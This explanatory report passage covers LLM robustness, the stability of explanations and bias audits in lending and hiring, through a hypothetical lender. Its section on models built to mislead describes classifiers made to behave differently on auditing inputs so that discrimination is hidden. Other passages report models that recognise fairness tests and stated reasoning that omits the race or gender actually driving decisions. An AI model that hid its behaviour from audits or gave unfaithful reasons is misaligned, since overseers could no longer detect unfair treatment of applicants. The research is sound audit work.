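Paraphrasing the questions had little effect on most models' performance, though an LLM wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier to read. Word-level changes lowered every model's performance, and the best commercial model's performance dropped nearly as much as that of a much smaller open model.

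Changes to the prompt accounted for more than 25% of the variation in whether the commercial models' answers were correct, and for about half in most open models. These shares are upper limits because the researchers ran each prompt only once and couldn't separate its effect from chance. Messing reports that four versions of a prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% on MMLU, one of the same benchmarks, and that prompt effects made up only 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score. The two results are compatible because effects on single answers largely cancel in an average, and because Messing didn't add typing errors.

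Newer results also suggest that rewording causes less trouble than typos. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 pairs of original and reworded prompts about which of two things to deal with first, and found no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour of four models. But in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 points when it reasoned before answering, the largest loss of any leading system in the test. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes typos more harmful, but the evidence is weak because they used only 100 questions. Romanou and colleagues found that written reasoning slightly reduced the average loss for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

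The evidence suggests limited progress. Rewording a question now has little effect on the average accuracy of most strong models, but typing errors still reduce it, and individual answers are much less stable than averages. Most of this evidence comes from questions with short answers. For open-ended text, the prompt's effect depends on the measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt explained 36% of the variation in how original a model's ideas were but only 4% of the variation in how many it produced.

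### Unfamiliar inputs

The lender knows which applications it used to fit the loan formula, so it can tell when new applicants differ from them. It usually can't do this for an LLM, whose training data are vast and often secret. A type of loan file that is new to the lender may be common on the web, and the reverse is also possible.

A model that scores well on familiar tests may not score well on unfamiliar ones. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tests whether models can work out what short programs do. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99.1% on the original tests, but on altered versions GPT-5.2's robustness measure was −19.5, while Gemini's was +0.25. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the original scores, or the pneumonia detector's trouble elsewhere from its first score.

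Writing style could be the equivalent of the hospital marker. Kunievsky and Evans point out that in the text LLMs learn from, tone and word choice often correlate with facts about the writer, even when the request is the same. A model might learn to treat a hurried, misspelled request as a sign of a careless borrower. The lender could test for this by having someone rewrite a sample of real loan files in different styles without changing the facts. The files would need to be real because a model that is robust on examination questions may not be robust on loan applications.

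### When explanations change

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that small changes in the data can also drastically change explanations. They cite work that found this problem to be worse for methods that alter the input, such as LIME, than for methods that use gradients.

An explanation can be unstable, changing a lot after a small change to the input, and still be correct. Suppose a lender uses two rules. If the debt ratio is below 0.4, it refuses anyone who earns less than 60 thousand. Otherwise, it refuses anyone with a missed payment. Two applicants each earn 50 thousand and have one missed payment, but their debt ratios are 0.39 and 0.41. The lender refuses the first because of income and the second because of the missed payment, so giving both applicants the same reason would be wrong for one of them.

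To find out whether the model or the explanation method is responsible, the lender can first run the method several times on the same input. If the model's outputs are deterministic, any variation must come from the method, for example from LIME's random choice of altered copies. If the results are steady for each applicant but differ between the two, the lender can change the factors listed in the explanations. Removing the missed payment would reverse the second refusal but not the first, which would confirm that the model itself treats the two applicants differently.

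Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for such differences in LLMs. They split a model's score for the correct answer into the effects of single words and the extra effects of words in combination. In the earlier example with features A and B, the effect of the combination is the prediction with both, minus the predictions with A alone and with B alone, plus the prediction with neither:

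0.8 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4

A alone contributes 0.2 and B alone 0.1, and with the starting value of 0.1 these add up to 0.8. The researchers made trivial changes to the prompt, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". In their case studies, 60–80% of the important effects changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even when the model's answer stayed the same. In tests on 50 open models, larger models and instruction-trained models were less sensitive.

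These effects reproduce the model's scores exactly for every combination of deleted words, so when the effects change, the model's behaviour has changed too. But many of those scores are for sentences with so many words missing that nobody would write them. The arithmetic may also magnify small shifts. The effect of a combination of eight words adds and subtracts 256 scores, so if each score shifted independently by about 0.05, the effect would typically shift by 0.05 × √256 = 0.8. This may partly explain why Qin and colleagues found combinations of many words to be the least stable. Their result is good evidence that a model can reach the same answer in different ways, but the percentages probably exaggerate how much its handling of ordinary prompts changes.

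A stable explanation can still be wrong. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) audited an LLM that wrote explanations of credit risk predictions. The prompt stated whether each factor had raised or lowered the risk, and the software always picked the most probable token, so repeated runs should give nearly the same text. The audit still found explanations that reversed a factor's effect. Even a lender that uses an LLM only to write refusal letters would need to check for this mistake.

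### Models built to mislead

In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could exploit the way LIME and SHAP work. Both methods run the model on artificial cases, which often look unlike real ones, so a developer can build a model that behaves differently on them. One of the researchers' classifiers used gender to make decisions about real applicants in a German credit dataset, but both methods could attribute its decisions to a harmless factor. The deception worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

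Those explanations were accurate in the sense that they described how the model treated the artificial cases. Methods that delete words from a prompt have a similar weakness, because the remaining text may look nothing like a real loan file. A lender can make this kind of deception harder by testing with complete, realistic files that differ in only one detail.

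## Bias: differences between groups and unfair treatment in one case

Comparing pairs of files that differ in one detail is also the standard way to test a model for discrimination. If that detail is the applicant's race, a different result suggests that the model would treat the same person differently because of race. To find out whether a model's refusals and mistakes fall more heavily on one group, the lender needs data on many applicants.

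### Approval rates and error rates

Suppose the lender runs a loan formula on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and knows who would repay, even among those it refuses.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Approved and would repay | 720 | 450 |
| Approved and would default | 80 | 50 |
| **Approval rate** | 80% | 50% |
| **Share of approved applicants who would repay** | 90% | 90% |
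| **Share of good borrowers refused** | 10% | 10% |
| **Share of defaulters approved** | 40% | 10% |

Approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups, and applicants who would repay are equally likely to be refused. But the approval rates differ, and an applicant who would default is four times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B.

Correcting one difference between the groups creates another. If the lender approved only 20 of group A's defaulters instead of 80, it would approve defaulters at the same rate in both groups, but 97% of group A's approved applicants would then repay, compared with 90% of group B's. If the lender instead raised group B's approval rate to 80%, it would make 800 loans to that group, and at most 500 would be repaid.

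Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this conflict. In terms of loans, it is

share of defaulters approved = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × r

where p is the share of the group that would repay (its base rate), v is the share of approved applicants who would repay, and r is the share of good borrowers approved. For group A this is 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.4, and for group B it is 1 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.1. If v and r are the same in both groups but p isn't, the share of defaulters approved has to differ. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) names two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction. Even perfect prediction would leave the approval rates here at 80% and 50%.

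### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that its scores indicated about the same risk for both groups. By ProPublica's own count, 63% of Black defendants with medium or high scores reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants with those scores.

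Both sets of figures can be right, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If 61% of the higher scores had been correct and COMPAS had missed 37% of reoffenders in both groups, Chouldechova's equation implies that 42% of the Black defendants who didn't reoffend would still have received a higher score, compared with 26% of the white defendants who didn't.

A rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, blamed ProPublica's finding of bias on faulty statistics. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in the data that had inflated the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, but correcting it had little effect on the error rates. The lasting disagreement is about which measure matters. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness. The equation shows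 only that a choice is necessary, so it can't resolve this disagreement.

### The same applicant in a different group

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define fairness for one person. A decision is counterfactually fair if its probability would be the same in a world where that person belonged to a different group:

P(Ŷ = y if A were a | x, a) = P(Ŷ = y if A were a′ | x, a)

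Here Ŷ is the decision, x stands for the applicant's details, a is the applicant's actual group and a′ is any other.

The test of Kusner and colleagues is stricter than changing only the applicant's group, because it also changes whatever the group has caused. The loan formula has no input for race, so swapping the applicant's race changes nothing. But suppose that prejudiced employers had kept the applicant's income down to 50 thousand when it would otherwise have been 80 thousand. Without that prejudice, the log-odds would have been −1 + 3.2 − 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.2, a probability of 0.55, and the lender would have approved the loan. The formula therefore fails their test, even though it passes the simple swap. Audits of LLMs mostly use the swap, which doesn't require anyone to work out how prejudice has affected an applicant's income.

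A model can pass the swap test for every applicant and still approve groups at different rates. The formula in the table could ignore group membership and approve 80% of one group and 50% of the other because their finances differ.

A model can also treat individuals unfairly when approval and error rates are the same across groups. Suppose groups A and B each have 500 salaried and 500 self-employed applicants, and half of each type would repay. A model approves only the salaried applicants in group A and only the self-employed ones in group B. Both groups have a 50% approval rate and identical error rates, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes an "unfairness score", the share of people whose result would change in this way, which here is 100%. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic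 Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) shows that for any model with equal approval rates, it is possible to construct a causal story that fits the data and under which the model is counterfactually unfair.

### How bias gets into a model

The loan formula learned from the staff's past decisions. If the staff had been harsher on one group, the formula would have copied that harshness as far as its inputs allowed, and doing so would have raised its accuracy score. Kusner and colleagues describe the same problem with arrest records. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so the absence of an arrest may mean only that nobody caught the person. This also applies to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, which counted new arrests.

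Removing the protected trait from a model's inputs doesn't help if another input can stand in for it. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, so an insurer charges more to insure red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them without recording race. In a linear model, adding race as an input would correct this.

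Skewed training data also cause bias, because a model learns less about groups that appear less often in the data. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American Language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and filters remove a disproportionate amount of it.

These problems also affect LLMs, and a trait is much harder to remove from text than from a table. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that LLMs can easily guess personal characteristics from people's Reddit profiles. It also gives the example of a story in which Alice has an easy trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting her origin would remove the reason the trip was easy.

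### What generated text adds

Human feedback can also introduce bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites a finding that reward models often give lower scores to text in African American Language, and so steer LLMs towards "White Mainstream English".

Measures such as equal error rates also require outcomes that can be counted, and an email draft can't be counted as an approval or an error. Anthis and colleagues argue that a general-purpose LLM can't be fair by these measures across all its uses, because the requirements differ for each combination of people, task and trait. But the lender has one use in mind and can still count approvals, and Anthis and colleagues recommend tests for particular contexts.

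Counting approvals misses harm in the text of the assessments. Two assessments may both recommend a loan, but one may call the applicant "reliable" while the other says "surprisingly reliable" or leaves out ten years of steady employment. Researchers call the unfair distribution of things like loans and jobs allocational harm, and demeaning portrayals representational harm. Attempts to prevent stereotypes can also introduce errors. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of historical soldiers and politicians in settings where nearly all such people were men of European descent.

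Researchers look for such harm by comparing open-ended answers. In studies that Anthis and colleagues review, researchers had models complete Wikipedia sentences about people of different races, genders and religions, and measured how toxic or positive the completions were. Others counted how often a model continued "Two muslims walked into a" with violence. Equal scores on these tests would not establish fairness, and a tone score would not reveal the missing employment record.

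### Dialect prejudice

Some associations appear only when the prompt doesn't mention the group. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, the newest being GPT-4. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into Standardized American English, and a further set of unpaired tweets. They put each tweet into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy" for the two dialects.

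The models linked African American English to adjectives more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in people, including those from the 1930s. When the prompts mentioned African Americans explicitly, the associations were much more positive.

The dialect also affected decisions. In invented trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models chose conviction for 68.7% of African American English speakers and 62.1% of Standardized American English speakers. In invented murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% and 22.8% of these speakers, respectively. The percentages are a poor guide to real verdicts because no court would decide a case this way, but nearly all the models were harsher on African American English speakers. Neither Appalachian English nor random errors in the text produced an effect that could explain the result.

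Human feedback seems to have improved only the models' overt descriptions of African Americans. When prompts named the group, the favourability of the adjectives linked to it, on a scale from −2 to 2, rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. When prompts used the dialect instead, the score was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

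### Hiring audits that point in opposite directions

Name-swap audits come from labour economics. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to American employers. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a similar test of 14 LLMs, with 24,024 pairs of candidates for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper describes this as a reversal between generations, though the older generation is a single model.

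*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) begins with simple hiring tests, with short candidate profiles and instructions, in which models told not to discriminate showed almost no bias. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and culture description. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6–9 points, even though they were still told not to discriminate. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but returned when the prompt also asked them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

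Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the bias, but removing it made little difference. In contrast, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of the job advertisement could change the direction of the bias. Some models favoured non-White candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language, and some penalized them when it emphasized cultural fit. An employer therefore can't assume that a model that passed a bias test with one advertisement will pass with another.

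### Lending audits

In lending, *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) changed the neighbourhood instead of the name. The study took 8,373 real US mortgage applications from areas with large minority populations and made a second version of each, set in a mostly White area of the same city region with a similar relative income. The prompt gave the minority share of the area's population as a number. Four small open models assessed both versions.

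Three of the four models refused the minority-area version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% for the same applicants in White areas. The same model favoured Black names most strongly in the hiring audit. The tasks differ and the incomes of the areas didn't match exactly, but the contrast is a strong reason not to describe a model as biased for or against a group in general.

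The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at almost the same rate. But when it refused both, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-area one, which could leave the applicant with more to fix before reapplying. Instructions against bias didn't reliably help, and across the models they widened the gap in how often the models gave "Other", the vaguest reason and the hardest to contest.

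Newer models appear less biased by applicants' names. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to study five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. It tested whether models favour minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalize them in side-by-side rankings, as an earlier study of charitable aid had reported. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference did.

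They also found a weakness in the usual side-by-side design. When the candidates were identical except for their names, the models ranked them equal every time, and when asked about the purpose of the request, identified it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. The models did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so such ties cannot be used to judge racial bias. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality, and the models volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time.

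The study is good evidence that a name alone now has little effect on short decisions by leading models. But it had only 12 basic profiles for each field, and it couldn't rule out a small penalty in the lending rankings. It also didn't cover dialect, neighbourhoods or the realistic details that brought bias back in 2025.

### How many repetitions?

When an LLM's output is sampled, a single name swap proves little, because two runs can differ by chance.

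To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in approval rates at the usual 5% significance level, the lender needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

runs with each name. For approval rates of 50% and 55%, that is 7.84 × 0.4975/0.0025, or about 1,560 runs. For rates of 90% and 95%, about 430 are enough, because there is less random variation.

All those runs would cover only one application and two names. Names can also suggest social class, so Vohra and Ravikiran used five names for each combination of race and gender. To learn about applicants in general, the lender should spread the runs over many applications.

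Only pairs with different decisions then provide evidence. If b pairs favour one group and c favour the other, McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used, computes

(|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

By chance alone, this exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, which gives 186.

To detect a five-point gap, the lender needs roughly 7.84 × d/0.05² pairs, where d is the share of pairs that disagree. If half disagree because of sampling, that is about 1,570 pairs. If only 5.8% disagree, as with GPT-3.5-turbo at temperature zero, about 180 would be enough, because a five-point gap would then mean that nearly all the disagreements went in the same direction. Repeating the same application at temperature zero adds little information.

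### Does looking inside the model help?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that bias is more likely to go undetected in complex models whose decisions are hard to explain. An LLM's stated reasons are an unreliable way to detect such bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

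The network's activations contain more information than its decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave the open model Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed in racially associated names. The decisions showed no bias, but the average difference between the two groups' activations grew through most of the network. Amplifying this difference and adding it back at sensitive layers could reverse nearly all decisions of some kinds. The effect was much weaker in the opposite direction, and the stronger direction varied between models.

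They conclude that testing outputs isn't enough. Their experiment shows that the model could use racial information, but they added at least five times the average difference, so it doesn't show that ordinary applications ever trigger the effect. They also tried and failed to trace the difference to particular features with sparse autoencoders.

Karvonen and Marks managed to reduce bias without such an explanation. Their method works as follows:

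1. Run the model on short texts about people of different races and genders, and average the activations for each group.
2. Use the difference between two groups' averages, adjusted for scale, as a direction u.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two averages along that direction.
4. When the model reads a résumé, move its activations v to the midpoint and leave everything else alone: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

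If the averages along the direction are 1 and 3, for example, the midpoint is 2, and an activation of 2.7 becomes 2. The researchers did this at every token and every layer. In four open models, it cut the gaps in interview rates from as much as 11 points to less than 2.5, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when a college affiliation, such as membership of a historically Black college's alumni network, was the only clue to race, although the directions came from texts that signalled race in other ways.

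An earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly with new prompts. The newer method lowered accuracy on the MMLU benchmark by 0.1 points for Mistral Small but by 3.7 for Gemma-3-12B. The tests covered only Black and White candidates and men and women, and most lacked detailed job descriptions.

Making a model ignore race addresses the local question of unfair treatment in one case, but groups with different incomes would still have different approval rates, such as the 80% and 50% in the table. The lender would also need labelled examples for every trait it wanted the model to ignore, so a bias nobody had thought to look for, such as one about religion, could remain.
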